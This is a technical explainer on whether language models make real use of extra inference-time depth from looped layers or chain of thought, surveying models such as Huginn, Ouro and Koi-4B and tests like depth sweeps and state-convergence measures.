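# Whether language models use extra inference-time depth, and how to tell

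## What extra depth is, and what it means to use it

Serial depth is the number of computation steps that must happen one after another before a language model produces an output. Developers can increase it by building the model with more layers, running the same layers several times, or letting the model write a chain of thought (reasoning text) before its answer. Each method takes more computing time at inference, the stage at which a finished model answers prompts, and each has been associated with better scores on reasoning problems. Better scores do not establish that all the added steps contribute, since it may be possible to delete some of them and get the same answer. Whether the steps contribute matters to people who forecast AI progress from computing power and to people who oversee models by reading their reasoning.

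### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector (a long list of numbers) called an embedding, then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, a layer has two parts. Attention brings information from earlier tokens' vectors into each token's vector, and a small feedforward network then processes each vector on its own. Each part adds its output to the vector it received, so every token has a running vector that starts as its embedding and collects a contribution from every layer. This running vector is the residual stream, an idea that Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) introduced in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. After the last layer, an output matrix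 converts the last token's vector into a probability for each token in the vocabulary. The model emits one token, appends it to the text and runs the whole stack again.

Within a single forward pass, information moves only from lower layers to higher ones. Attention in layer 10 can use what layer 9 computed for earlier tokens, but nothing from layer 11. A 24-layer model can therefore perform at most 24 layers' worth of sequential steps before it produces the next token, however long the prompt is.

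Computing ((3+4)×2)−5 by hand takes three steps in order, because each operation after the first needs the previous result. A modern model has more than enough layers for three steps, and a network could use fewer, because "double it and subtract five" is a single rule that one part of the network can prepare while another part adds 3 and 4. Other problems seem to allow no such shortcut. In *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis*, Liu, Preechakul and colleagues (2025) give the example of Rule 110, in which a row of cells updates by eight simple rules. To find a cell in the thousandth row, a general method has to compute the rows before it. The researchers call a problem inherently serial if no network of reasonable width can solve it with a depth that grows much more slowly than the problem does, and they conclude that a transformer with a fixed number of layers cannot solve such problems in general.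 This conclusion depends on a widely held but unproven assumption in complexity theory. It also concerns the worst case, so a parallel method may still solve most of the instances that people care about.

### More computation is not always more depth

Liu and colleagues use Sudoku to separate serial depth from total computation. Many easy puzzles together may take as much computation as one hard puzzle. Extra processors speed up the easy puzzles because many blanks can be filled in at the same time. In the hard puzzle, each blank depends on others, so the extra processors are idle.

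The same gap appears in a very small network. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) works out the depth of a network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each, and one output. Each operation can take only one or two numbers, so adding four numbers takes two rounds of pairwise addition. The two hidden layers and the output contribute 2, 4 and 3 steps, so the longest chain has 9 steps. Counting every product, addition and activation gives 47 operations. A wider network would do many more operations with almost no increase in the length of the chain. Sampling a hundred separate answers from a language model also takes a hundred times the computation without making any single answer deeper.

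Adding new layers to a model increases both its depth and its number of weights, while looping, which runs the same layers again, adds depth without adding weights. Raschka, who writes about language-model architectures, describes Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model that sends its vectors through the same 22 layers twice. It needs as much computation and attention cache as a 44-layer model but has about half the layer weights. Raschka also thinks it highly likely that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra loops its layers, based on a press report that OpenAI has not confirmed. Looping doesn't save time over using separate layers, because each loop has to finish before the next can start. *LoopCoder-v2* (2026) therefore counts every extra loop as another full pass through the shared layers.

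Reasoning tokens add depth because each output token is fed back in as input, so the next pass can build on the result of the last one. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) proves that a transformer with a fixed number of layers can solve any problem that a Boolean circuit with T gates can solve, if it can write T intermediate tokens. Similarly, loops escape the limit of a fixed stack only if their number can grow with the size of the problem. In this theory, a model that always runs four loops is just a deeper fixed stack.

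In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) tested how much depth helps without extra weights. They trained small transformers to add up to 32 three-digit numbers with no written steps. On sums of 32 numbers, a single layer got 0.0% right, the same design looped 12 times got 99.6%, and an ordinary 12-layer model with twelve times as many layer weights got 100%. The task evidently needs depth far more than parameters. However, the experiment does not separate the effect of depth from that of computation, because the looped layer also did twelve times as much computation as the single layer.

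The proof and the experiment both concern capacity. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, and the experiment shows that a model trained only on sums can learn them. Neither gives much reason to believe that a general language model uses its extra steps on a particular prompt.

### How a looped model runs

A looped model has up to three parts. The prelude is a few ordinary layers that turn the prompt into vectors the loop can work on. The core is the block of layers that repeats. The coda is a few more layers that turn the final state into a prediction. Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, built the model Huginn on this plan. For a prompt x and r loops, it computes

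e = P(x)

s₀ = random noise

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, 2, …, r

p = C(sᵣ)

The prelude P runs once and produces the embedded prompt e. The state s starts as noise. At each loop, the core R joins the current state to e, uses a learned matrix to reduce the pair to normal width, and runs the result through its layers to get the next state. After r loops, the coda C converts the state into p, the probabilities for the next token.

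Huginn is a re-read loop because e enters at every pass. Geiping and colleagues justify this design by comparing it with gradient descent, which improves a guess in small steps and needs the data at each step. They argue that if the prompt entered only at the start, the end point would depend only on where the run began. With the prompt present throughout, training can push the model towards the same end point from any starting noise.

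The other common design is the carry loop, which takes in the prompt once and afterwards has only its own state to go on:

h₀ = embedding of x

hₜ = M(hₜ₋₁), for t = 1, 2, …, T

M is the repeated stack, and an output matrix decodes the last state. The standard example is the Ouro family of models, from *Scaling Latent Reasoning via Looped Language Models* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Ouro repeats its entire stack, with no separate prelude or coda.

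| Model | Parameters | Distinct layers | Loops | Layer applications per token | Prompt enters |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Huginn | 3.5 billion | 8 (2 prelude, 4 core, 2 coda) | random in training, mean 32 | 132 at 32 loops | at every loop |
| Ouro 1.4B | 1.4 billion | 24, all looped | 4 | 96 | once |
| Ouro 2.6B | 2.6 billion | 48, all looped | 4 | 192 | once |

Parameter counts are a poor guide to how much computation these models use. Geiping and colleagues estimate that training Huginn took about as much computation as training an ordinary 32-billion-parameter transformer. In return, the loops can pass much more information from one step to the next than written tokens can. Huginn's vocabulary has 65,536 entries, so a written token can carry at most 16 bits from the top of the stack back to the bottom, whereas the state passed between loops holds 5,280 numbers for each token.

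The two teams also trained for depth differently, which affects what later tests can show. Geiping and colleagues sampled a new loop count at each training step, usually somewhat below 32 but occasionally far above it, so Huginn was trained to produce an answer after many different numbers of loops. To save memory, they sent the training signal back through only the last eight loops. Zhu and colleagues began with eight loops but cut the number to four after sudden jumps in the training loss. They computed a prediction loss after every loop, weighted by a halting gate (a trained component that decides when to stop), so each of Ouro's four states had to support a prediction. Training that scores only the output after a fixed last loop puts no such pressure on the earlier states. Any model can also do badly at loop counts that were not used in training, which Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad (2026),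 in *Solve the Loop*, describe as a mismatch between the computation in training and in use. A poor score at an unfamiliar depth therefore doesn't prove that depth itself is useless.

These ideas are older than large language models. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, let a network learn how many steps to take on each input, but had to penalize each step because such networks otherwise tend to run for as long as they can. A high step count is therefore weak evidence that the steps were necessary. Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Transformers*, applied one transformer layer repeatedly, with a separate stopping point for each token. On a set of story questions, their model averaged 2.3 steps per token when the answer depended on one fact and 3.8 when it depended on three. Bai, Kolter and Koltun (2019), in *Deep Equilibrium Models*,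 noticed that repeated layers change the state less and less until it reaches a fixed point, which another loop leaves unchanged, so they solved for that point directly instead of looping.

### Five meanings of "used"

When someone writes that a model uses its extra depth, the sentence can stand for any of five claims about a step:

- The state changes. The residual stream differs before and after the step.
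- The prediction changes. The model's top token differs before and after the step.
- The answer improves. The prediction is better after the step than before it.
- Removal does harm. Without the step, the final output gets worse.
- Later steps build on earlier sub-results. The step computes something that a later step takes as its input.

Suppose a looped model is computing ((3+4)×2)−5, which equals 9, and an investigator decodes its top prediction after every loop.

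A looped model's state can keep changing after its prediction has stopped changing. Suppose the prediction is already 9 after loop 3. If loop 4 stretches the state vector and turns it slightly, in directions that barely affect the output matrix's result, the prediction is still 9. Something like this could be happening in Ouro. Blayney, Arroyo and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models*, ran several looped models for 128 loops and found that Huginn's state settled quickly while that of Ouro 1.4B kept drifting. The drift alone doesn't show whether any answer changed with it.

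If loop 4 instead turns the 9 into an 8, the prediction changes and the answer gets worse. Across a benchmark, as many answers can go from right to wrong as from wrong to right, so accuracy can stay the same while the model keeps changing its output.

A step can improve the answer without being necessary. Suppose the decoded predictions are 14 after loop 3, 9 after loop 4 and 9 after loop 5, the final loop. Loop 4 improves the answer, but if we remove it and pass the state from loop 3 straight to loop 5, the output is still 9. This is because the loops share their weights, so loop 5 does to that state what loop 4 would have done. Ordinary layers have different weights, but a later layer may still make up for a missing one.

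A step can also be necessary without being a step of reasoning. The whole expression may have been in the training data, and the model may have recalled the answer in its first loop, in a form that the coda cannot decode. The next two loops would then only adjust the vector's length and direction so that the coda can decode it. Removing them would make the output nonsense, even though no state in the run encoded 7 or 14.

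For the last claim to be true, the model has to form the 7, double that 7, and subtract five from the result. Finding a 7 in the state after loop 1 suggests this, but the model might compute the 7 and then ignore it. A better check is to replace the 7 with an 8 and see whether the output becomes 11, as it should if later loops use the sub-result. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (2025) reports decoding the states in Huginn's loops on arithmetic problems to look for such intermediate results. The decoding found little evidence of them but did not rule them out, and the paper leaves interventions on the state to future work.

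A later claim among the five can hold even when an earlier one fails. For example, the 7 and the 14 might be stored in directions that the output matrix doesn't use. The decoded prediction would then stay the same through the first two loops, even though the answer depends on both. So an unchanged prediction doesn't prove that a step did nothing.

### Idle computation, and which test bears on what

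Idle computation is computation that can be removed without changing the output, or its quality, on the inputs tested. An idle loop may still change the state, and it may even improve the prediction at that point in the run, as loop 4 did in the five-loop example. Loops can also be idle individually but not as a group. In the same example, either of the last two loops could be removed, but removing both would make the output 14. Written reasoning can be idle too. Suppose a model writes out 7, 14 and 9, then writes a paragraph checking the sum. The check is idle on that prompt if the answer is 9 with or without it.

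The qualifier "on the inputs tested" matters because a loop that has no effect on short sums may be essential on long ones. Computation can also help during training but contribute little at inference. Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad trained models in which one network proposes an output and a second, looped network refines it to a fixed point. During training, the first network's proposals moved so close to the fixed point that the second network could be removed afterwards with little loss in performance.

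Each kind of test addresses a different claim. Measuring the distance between successive states shows only whether the state changes. Decoding an intermediate state shows whether the prediction changes, provided the decoding is reliable at that depth. One way to do this is the logit lens, which applies the model's own output matrix to the state. Skipping or damaging a step, or cutting a chain of thought short and making the model answer at once, tests whether removing computation hurts performance. To find out whether later steps build on a sub-result, an experimenter has to alter the sub-result and see whether the answer changes accordingly. A forced-depth run, in which the experimenter sets the loop count and switches off any stopping rule, tests whether answers improve with depth. In a looped model with shared weights, a shorter run is also a removal test, and it is the natural place to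 begin because it requires only a benchmark and one changed setting.

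## Run the same model at several depths

The simplest test of extra depth takes one finished looped model and makes forced-depth runs at several loop counts. The weights stay the same throughout, so any change in the score comes from the loops and not from extra training or a larger model. The procedure has four steps:

1. Switch off the halting gate, or any other stopping rule, so that every token gets the same number of loops.
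2. Run the same questions, with the same prompts and sampling settings, at one loop, two loops and so on up to the highest count used in training, and then at a few higher counts.
3. Plot the score against the number of loops, and note where the curve flattens and where it falls.
4. Add a horizontal line for an ordinary model with the same layers and training data but no loop.

A curve that is flat from the first loop suggests that the later loops are idle on those questions. Geiping and colleagues got this result from an early attempt at training Huginn. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, was the same with 1 loop as with 32, because the core did not use the state it received from the previous loop. The team changed the normalization layers, lowered the learning rate and restarted training, and in the new run perplexity improved with more loops. The test can therefore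 catch loops that are idle across a whole model, but for smaller effects it helps to compare individual answers as well as total scores.

### Choosing the questions

The questions should need several steps that depend on each other. Tests of factual recall work poorly because looping doesn't seem to help a model store facts. Zhu and colleagues trained small models to memorize invented biographies and found that looped and ordinary models both stored about two bits per parameter. A model that uses its loops well on other tasks could therefore get nearly the same factual recall score at every depth.

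The number of loops that improve accuracy also depends on the prompt. Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, with different numbers of worked examples in the prompt. Accuracy levelled off after 8 to 12 loops with no examples, around 20 with one example, and around 32 with 25 to 50 examples. Someone who tested only prompts without examples would have concluded that most of Huginn's loops don't improve its accuracy.

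The experimenter also has to decide whether the model may write a chain of thought. Written steps can make up for missing loops, so a flat curve from a model that writes them doesn't show that the loops do nothing. Without a chain of thought, the curve measures only what happens inside the model before each answer token, but the model may fail at every depth. For example, Huginn's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, is nearly flat across loop counts when the model can't write out its reasoning. It is best to run both versions and record the output length along with the score.

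### Koi-4B: higher scores and shorter answers

In *One Model to Loop Them All*, Ladhak, Acharya and colleagues (2026) ran this kind of sweep on Koi-4B, a general language model with four billion parameters. Koi-4B is a re-read loop with 52 layers, counting attention and feedforward layers separately, and the middle 24 repeat. The team pretrained it with one loop for the first half of the data and with one to four loops, chosen at random, for the second half. They then tested the finished model at each loop count on their own version of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmarks in coding, science, tool use and knowledge.

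| Koi-4B | 1 loop | 2 loops | 3 loops | 4 loops |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Index estimate | 18 | 26 | 28 | 29 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks) | 12.1% | 22.9% | 26.5% | 28.0% |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 17.7% | 28.0% | 30.8% | 33.4% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 88.8% | 96.6% | 97.2% | 97.2% |
| AA-Omniscience accuracy (factual recall) | 8.1% | 8.8% | 8.6% | 9.3% |
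| Output length, relative to one loop | 100% | 78% | 70% | 67% |

The second loop adds 8 of the 11 index points. The bottom row is an average over eight benchmarks, and results vary widely among them. On Terminal-Bench, output at four loops was half as long as at one loop, while on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it hardly changed. Ladhak and colleagues see the shorter output as consistent with loops replacing written reasoning. This is plausible, but they ran each setting only once and did not check which parts of the text disappeared. A model that makes fewer mistakes would also write less, because it has less to correct.

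Shorter answers offset part of the extra computation. The team timed a closely related 4B model on a single graphics processor. Generating a token took 1.36 times as long with two loops as with one, and 2.06 times as long with four. Accounting for the shorter output, they estimate that Koi-4B takes about 6% longer to generate a whole answer at two loops and 40% longer at four. The wait for the first token grows more, to 2.33 times as long at four loops as at one, because the model must first process the whole prompt at the chosen depth.

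A saturated benchmark can hide a model's use of extra depth. On MATH-500, the score stays at 97.2% from three loops to four, but only 14 of the 500 problems remain unsolved after three loops. On SciCode, where there is more room to improve, the fourth loop adds 2.6 points. The recall row is nearly flat, as the biography experiment would predict.

It is less clear why the index flattens after the second loop. Most questions may need no more depth, or the later loops may have had less training. In the mixed-depth phase of pretraining, 67.5% of examples reached a second loop but only 22.5% reached a fourth, and the final reinforcement-learning stage used one loop on more than half of its prompts. Ladhak and colleagues have not tested whether more training at four loops would raise the index at the later loops.

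Koi-4B has no ordinary counterpart, so its scores alone can't show whether its one-loop score is artificially low. The team did train a matched pair of 4B models, one ordinary and one looped, on a trillion tokens each. Over ten benchmarks, the ordinary model averaged 65.65, while the looped model averaged 65.13 at one loop, 70.85 at two, 72.08 at three and 72.38 at four. Because the one-loop score is so close to the ordinary model's, nearly all of the later gain is a real advantage over a model of the same size. Results on individual benchmarks were less regular. On HumanEval, a programming test, the looped model scored highest at two loops, with 66.5%, and fell to 64.0% at four, though that is a difference of only about four problems.

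### When the one-loop score is artificially low

Most looped models do much worse when run for one loop than an ordinary model with the same layers. Ladhak and colleagues call this gap the one-loop tax. It makes the loops look more valuable than they are, because the first few only recover performance that the ordinary model has without looping.

Huginn is a clear case, because its training very rarely used a single loop. Geiping and colleagues also trained a twin with the same layers and a single pass through the core. After 180 billion tokens, the scores on ARC-Easy, an easier set of science questions, were:

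- Huginn with 1 loop: 34.0%
- the twin: 46.4%
- Huginn with 32 loops: 53.6%

Huginn beats its twin by 7 points, so crediting the loops with the almost 20 points on its own curve would overstate their benefit. More training did not fix the one-loop score, which had reached only 34.9% by 800 billion tokens, while the 32-loop score had climbed to 69.9%. The finished model scored 57.2% with 4 loops, 66.1% with 8 and 68.4% with 16, so the last 24 loops added less than four points.

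Huginn's results on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test, are harder to interpret. Geiping and colleagues describe the model as close to its peak after 8 loops, but their results table lists 45.1% at 8 loops and 65.2% at 32. A change in how they normalized the scores might explain the difference.

The problem also occurs at higher loop counts. Ladhak and colleagues trained a series of half-billion-parameter models, each at one fixed loop count. Every model had its lowest loss (its error in predicting text) at the count it was trained on and got worse with more or fewer loops. They compared these with a model trained on a mixture of one to five loops, whose loss fell from 1.683 at one loop to 1.627 at five. The specialist trained only at one loop reached 1.660. Against that baseline, the mixed model's gain at five loops is 0.033 rather than 0.056. The smaller figure probably understates the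 value of depth, because a specialist trained at five loops also has a lower loss there than the mixed model. The fairest comparison is between separate models, each trained for the depth at which it runs, but this requires a full training run for each depth.

This problem should affect Ouro less, because its training scored the prediction after each of its four loops. Zhu and colleagues tested both sizes at one to eight loops. They also tested the Thinking versions, which they had fine-tuned to write long chains of thought. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam across many subjects, and OlympiadBench is a set of olympiad-level math and science problems.

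| Loops | MMLU, 1.4B base | MMLU, 2.6B base | OlympiadBench, 1.4B Thinking | OlympiadBench, 2.6B Thinking |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 41.2% | 51.6% | 2.2% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 60.4% | 67.6% | 59.7% | 68.6% |
| 3 | 66.7% | 73.6% | 70.7% | 75.6% |
| 4 (most in final training) | 67.5% | 74.6% | 71.6% | 76.4% |
| 5 | 66.6% | 74.4% | 72.3% | 71.9% |
| 6 | 65.8% | 73.8% | 69.5% | 69.2% |
| 8 | 64.5% | 72.2% | 66.8% | 39.3% |

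The fourth loop adds about one point in every column. The most striking change is on OlympiadBench, where the smaller model scores almost nothing with one loop and 59.7% with two. Zhu and colleagues say the very low one-loop scores confirm that repeated refinement is essential for these tasks. But the scores also fit another explanation, which is that small losses in reliability compound because one bad token can ruin a long solution. If 99.9% of tokens are acceptable, a solution of 1,000 tokens has a 37% chance of containing no bad ones. At 99%, the chance is about 1 in 23,000. One loop might therefore be enough for most of the reasoning but too unreliable for a long solution. Compounding could also explain why the larger Thinking model lost half its score at eight loops while the base model lost only two points on multiple-choice questions.

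### Tool calls and retrofitted models

In *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026), Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò varied both the kind of task and the depth. They fine-tuned models to call software functions and tested them on requests of increasing complexity. The simplest requests in their main benchmark, BFCL, need one call, with only one function available. Others require a choice between functions, or several separate calls. Another benchmark, NESTful, has requests in which one call's output becomes an input to the next, such as turning a list of numbers into a string and then cleaning it up.

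Researchers ran Ouro at one to four loops, and retrofitted versions of Llama-3.2-1B and OLMo-2-1B at one, two, four and eight. Retrofitted models start as ordinary pretrained transformers, and developers later make a group of middle layers repeat and train the model further. For the smaller Ouro and the Llama model, accuracy on the simplest requests levelled off early, while accuracy on requests for several calls kept rising. The larger Ouro was close to its highest accuracy on every type of request after three loops. On NESTful, success rose with depth for both Ouro models and the Llama model, though the Llama model remained far weaker.

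We would expect roughly this pattern if loops perform dependent steps, but the BFCL results are weaker evidence for that than they seem. The calls in a BFCL request are independent, so a model doesn't have to work them out in sequence. They do require a longer output, with more chances for error. NESTful is the better test because its later calls depend on earlier ones.

Popescu and colleagues also compared the retrofitted models at eight loops with their ordinary parent models, after giving both the same fine-tuning. The looped Llama model scored 32.9% overall on BFCL, against 21.4% for its parent. The gap was smaller for OLMo, at 41.8% against 39.1%, and the looped version did worse than its parent on the simplest requests. The retrofit's further training could account for some of these differences, so the sweep on fixed weights is more informative about the effect of the loops themselves.

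In one of their examples, the request about the list and the string, the smaller Ouro at one loop called a function that didn't exist and left out the second call. At two loops it produced both calls, but one of the functions still didn't exist and the reference between the calls was broken. At three loops both calls were right, and a fourth loop left them unchanged. Each run generated its text from the start at a different depth, so the improvement doesn't mean that loop 1 chose a function and loop 2 used that choice. A higher score at three loops is equally compatible with stepwise reasoning and with a general improvement in the quality of each token.

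### When more loops make the answer worse

A falling score past the trained depth shows that the extra loops are changing the model's output, because loops that did nothing would leave the score the same. Zhu and colleagues found, for example, that Ouro's responses to harmful requests kept getting safer beyond four loops even as its benchmark scores slipped.

In some models, later loops undo correct work. Li, Muhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals*, call this latent overthinking. They studied it in TRM, a puzzle solver with seven million parameters that passes its newest state to the next loop in full, whatever its quality. On very hard Sudoku puzzles, TRM's accuracy peaked at 62.2% after 468 layer applications and fell to 58.1% after 1,872. The size of this drop is uncertain, because in another comparison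 the same paper reports 83.65% accuracy for TRM after 24,960 applications. The records of individual cells are more convincing. Of the cells TRM had right halfway through a run, 20.9% turned wrong at least once before the end.

Their alternative, InfiLoop, is a solver of the same size that moves only part of the way towards each new output:

hₜ = hₜ₋₁ + γₜ(zₜ − hₜ₋₁)

In this formula, h is the state that goes into the next loop, z is the newest output of the repeated block, and γ is a number between 0 and 1. A small γ mostly keeps the old state, and a γ near 1 mostly replaces it. The model computes γ by scoring the new output against the accumulated earlier outputs, with older ones counting for less. On average, γ stayed near 0.40 while a puzzle was unsolved, jumped to 0.91 at the update that completed the board, and then settled at 0.56. Only 2.4% of InfiLoop's correct cells turned wrong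 in the second half of a run. Among the puzzles both models solved by the halfway point, TRM lost 19.7% over the 36 updates after solving them, while InfiLoop lost none.

InfiLoop's accuracy also kept rising far beyond its training depth of 504 layer applications. It solved 86.5% of puzzles after 936 applications, 90.9% after 1,872, 92.4% after 3,744 and 92.74% after 24,960. The model therefore does keep improving past 20,000 effective steps, if a step means one executed layer. But over the last 21,000 steps, it gained only about one more solved puzzle in 300.

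A score can also fall because the model keeps applying the task's rule after it reaches the answer. In *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model*, Shapiro (2026) added a loop to the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B and trained it on puzzles that give a rule (Ben passes to Max, Max passes to Eve, Eve passes to Kai) and ask for the name reached by starting at Ben and applying the rule three times. Training first rewarded the right name after every loop (Max, then Eve, then Kai) and later rewarded only the final answer. Shapiro then ran the model for more loops than a puzzle needed. In 93.0% of the extra loops, the state decoded to the next name in the chain. It stayed on the correct answer in 1 of 384 cases.

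On an ordinary plot, this model would look terrible past the third loop, even though it does exactly one step of work per loop. Giving each puzzle as many loops as it has steps, and plotting accuracy against puzzle length, fixes this. A version trained on chains of up to 12 steps got 97.7% right at 12 steps, 85.9% at 16, 70.3% at 18 and 10.9% at 22. Shapiro found the same reach, about one and a half times the trained length, for several training lengths. This is much better evidence of stepwise computation than a rising benchmark score, but it concerns a procedure the model was deliberately trained to perform. Outside that procedure, the loops did harm: on ARC-Challenge, an earlier version matched the original model's 155 correct answers with one loop but got only 71 with eight.

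### Why puzzle solvers and language models have different curves

The longest useful runs come from small networks that solve one kind of puzzle. The performance of general language models tends to level off after two to four loops, or after a few dozen in Huginn's case. Part of the difference is that loops vary in size. One pass through InfiLoop's repeated block runs 2 narrow layers, while one loop of the smaller Ouro runs 24 much wider ones. Li and colleagues estimate that InfiLoop's longest run takes 17 trillion operations per puzzle. By the usual estimate of two operations per parameter per token, a four-billion-parameter language model uses the same number to write about 2,000 tokens.

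The tasks also differ in what they require from the loops. A Sudoku solver fills in the whole board at once and writes no intermediate text, so every chain of deductions has to happen inside the loops, and harder puzzles have longer chains. After 1,872 layer applications, InfiLoop solved every puzzle with 45 to 51 empty cells but only 59.5% of those with 60. *Step-resolved data attribution for looped transformers* (2026) reports a similar effect of difficulty in another small Sudoku solver, trained with 32 loops on average. Its method estimates how strongly training examples influence a prediction through each loop, and on hard puzzles that influence faded more slowly over the later loops.

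A language model can spread its work over many tokens, so it needs only enough depth at each step to choose the next token, and many tokens, such as the end of a common phrase, need very little. Some of its errors come from missing facts, which more loops cannot supply. It also gets less practice at depth during training. Li and colleagues trained InfiLoop to improve the same board over 12 rounds, whereas Koi-4B never ran more than four loops in training. A language model's curve may therefore flatten early because its tasks need little depth per token, because it has had little training at greater depths, or both. Running a single finished model at several depths cannot separate these causes.

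## Measure how much the internal state changes

If accuracy stays flat over the later loops, the internal state may have stopped changing, or it may still be changing in ways that don't affect the answer. To find out which, an investigator can save the state after every loop of a forced-depth run and measure how much it changed. The test needs no answer key, so it works on any text, and it can show where the change stops.

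### Four measurements

Let sᵢ be one token's state after loop i, pᵢ the prediction decoded from that state, and ‖s‖ the length of a vector. The common measurements are:

- Relative step: ‖sᵢ − sᵢ₋₁‖ / ‖sᵢ₋₁‖
- Cosine similarity of successive states: (sᵢ · sᵢ₋₁) / (‖sᵢ‖ ‖sᵢ₋₁‖)
- Distance to a late reference state: ‖sᵢ − s_N‖, where N is the last loop of a long run
- KL divergence between successive predictions: Σ pᵢ(v) ln(pᵢ(v) / pᵢ₋₁(v)), summed over every token v in the vocabulary

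The relative step measures the size of an update relative to the state's length, but not its direction, so a state that alternates between two points can score the same as one that moves steadily away. *LoopCoder-v2* therefore also compares the directions of successive updates. The cosine between two updates is near 1 if the second continues in the same direction as the first, near 0 if they are at right angles, and negative if the second reverses the first. In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) found that loop updates became smaller over training and closer to right angles with one another. They interpret this as a sign that the loops refine fine structure and don't merely push the state in one direction.

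Cosine similarity is 1 when two states point in the same direction, whatever their lengths. Small turns barely change it, so a turn that moves the state by 2% of its length still gives a similarity of 0.9998. A few very large entries in the state can also dominate the result. *Decoding Looped Transformers Better for (Almost) Free* (2026) reduces this problem by rescaling every dimension of the state before the comparison.

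The distance to a late reference shows whether the state is approaching one place. But it falls to zero at loop N by construction, even if the state would have kept moving in loop N + 1.

KL divergence ignores any part of the state that doesn't affect the decoded prediction. It is also a poor guide to whether the model's top token changes. Suppose only two tokens are possible. If their probabilities go from 90% and 10% to 80% and 20%, the divergence is 0.044 and the top token stays the same. If they go from 51% and 49% to 49% and 51%, the divergence is only 0.0008, but the top token changes.

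### From step sizes to a convergence depth

Huang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Looped Models Done Right*, define a token's convergence depth as the first loop from which the relative step stays below a threshold until the end of the run. They set the threshold at 2%.

For example, suppose a state has just two numbers. It starts at (100, 40), and every loop halves the second number.

| Loop | State | Step | Relative step | Cosine similarity | Distance to (100, 0) |
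| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | (100, 20) | 20 | 18.6% | 0.983 | 20 |
| 2 | (100, 10) | 10 | 9.8% | 0.995 | 10 |
| 3 | (100, 5) | 5 | 5.0% | 0.9988 | 5 |
| 4 | (100, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5% | 0.9997 | 2.5 |
| 5 | (100, 1.25) | 1.25 | 1.2% | 0.9999 | 1.25 |
| 6 | (100, 0.625) | 0.625 | 0.6% | 0.99998 | 0.625 |

The convergence depth is 5. It would be 2 with a threshold of 10% and 6 with a threshold of 1%, so the number means little unless the threshold is given. The cosine similarity is already 0.983 after the first loop, although that loop moved the state by almost a fifth of its length.

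A state can take a small step while it is still far from its end point. Here each step is half the one before, so the remaining distance equals the last step. If each step were 90% as long as the one before, the remaining distance would be nine times the last step, and a token whose latest step was 2% of its length could still have 18% to travel. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also shrink towards zero, but their sum grows without limit, so a state that takes such steps in one direction never settles.

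### Fixed points and re-reading the prompt

The state in the example is approaching (100, 0), which is a fixed point because halving zero changes nothing. In general, a fixed point is a state h\* for which h\* = F(h\*, e), where F is one full loop and e is the embedded prompt. A looped model that reaches one exactly stays there, because its weights and inputs don't change. But an ordinary transformer has different weights in each layer, so even if one layer barely changes the state, the next may change it a lot.

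It is easiest to see why the prompt matters with a state of one number. Suppose each loop halves the state and adds the prompt's value:

hₜ₊₁ = 0.5hₜ + e

If e is 50, the state approaches 100 from any starting point, and if e is 10, it approaches 20. The end point depends on the prompt, not on the starting point. Without the re-reading, the rule is hₜ₊₁ = 0.5hₜ, and the state approaches 0 for every prompt.

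Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026) apply the same reasoning to full-sized states in *Parcae*. They split one loop's update into a linear part and a non-linear part, which contains the attention and feedforward layers, and then drop the non-linear part:

hₜ₊₁ = Ahₜ + Be

A and B are matrices. If the state settles, the end point and the remaining gap are

h\* = (I − A)⁻¹Be

hₜ − h\* = Aᵗ(h₀ − h\*)

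where I is the identity matrix. The gap shrinks to zero from every starting state only if the spectral radius of A, written ρ(A), is below 1. The spectral radius is the largest absolute value among the matrix's eigenvalues, the factors by which it stretches or shrinks vectors along certain directions. A model that simply adds the prompt to the state has ρ(A) = 1, so an old error never fades. Huginn's method, in which a learned matrix combines the two, allows any value. Prairie and colleagues found that training runs that diverged had learned a spectral radius of 1 or more, while those that converged stayed below 1. Their own design, Parcae, keeps it below 1 by construction. It trained successfully at all five learning rates they tried, while the unconstrained baseline did so only at the lowest.

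The spectral radius describes whether errors grow or shrink over many loops. In *Spectral Margins and Memory Routing in Looped Transformers*, Buehlmaier (2026) showed with a very small variant of Parcae that an error can grow in a single loop even near a stable fixed point. Suppose a loop halves both numbers in the state and also adds twice the old second number to the first. Its spectral radius is 0.5, so errors eventually shrink, but an error of (0, 1) first grows to (2, 0.5). It then becomes (2, 0.25), then (1.5, 0.125), and keeps shrinking toward zero. An error that grows in one loop is therefore weak evidence of instability.

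The linear formula leaves out most of what a transformer does, but *Stability and Generalization in Looped Transformers* (Labovich, 2026) proves a related result for non-linear loops. Without re-reading, the fixed points are isolated from one another for almost all settings of the weights. The weights determine these points, and the prompt can only affect which one the loop reaches. Re-reading allows the fixed point to shift smoothly as the prompt changes. This suggests that a carry loop such as Ouro would lose most of the prompt's detail if its state settled completely. However, the result applies to the limit of many loops, and Ouro normally runs only four.

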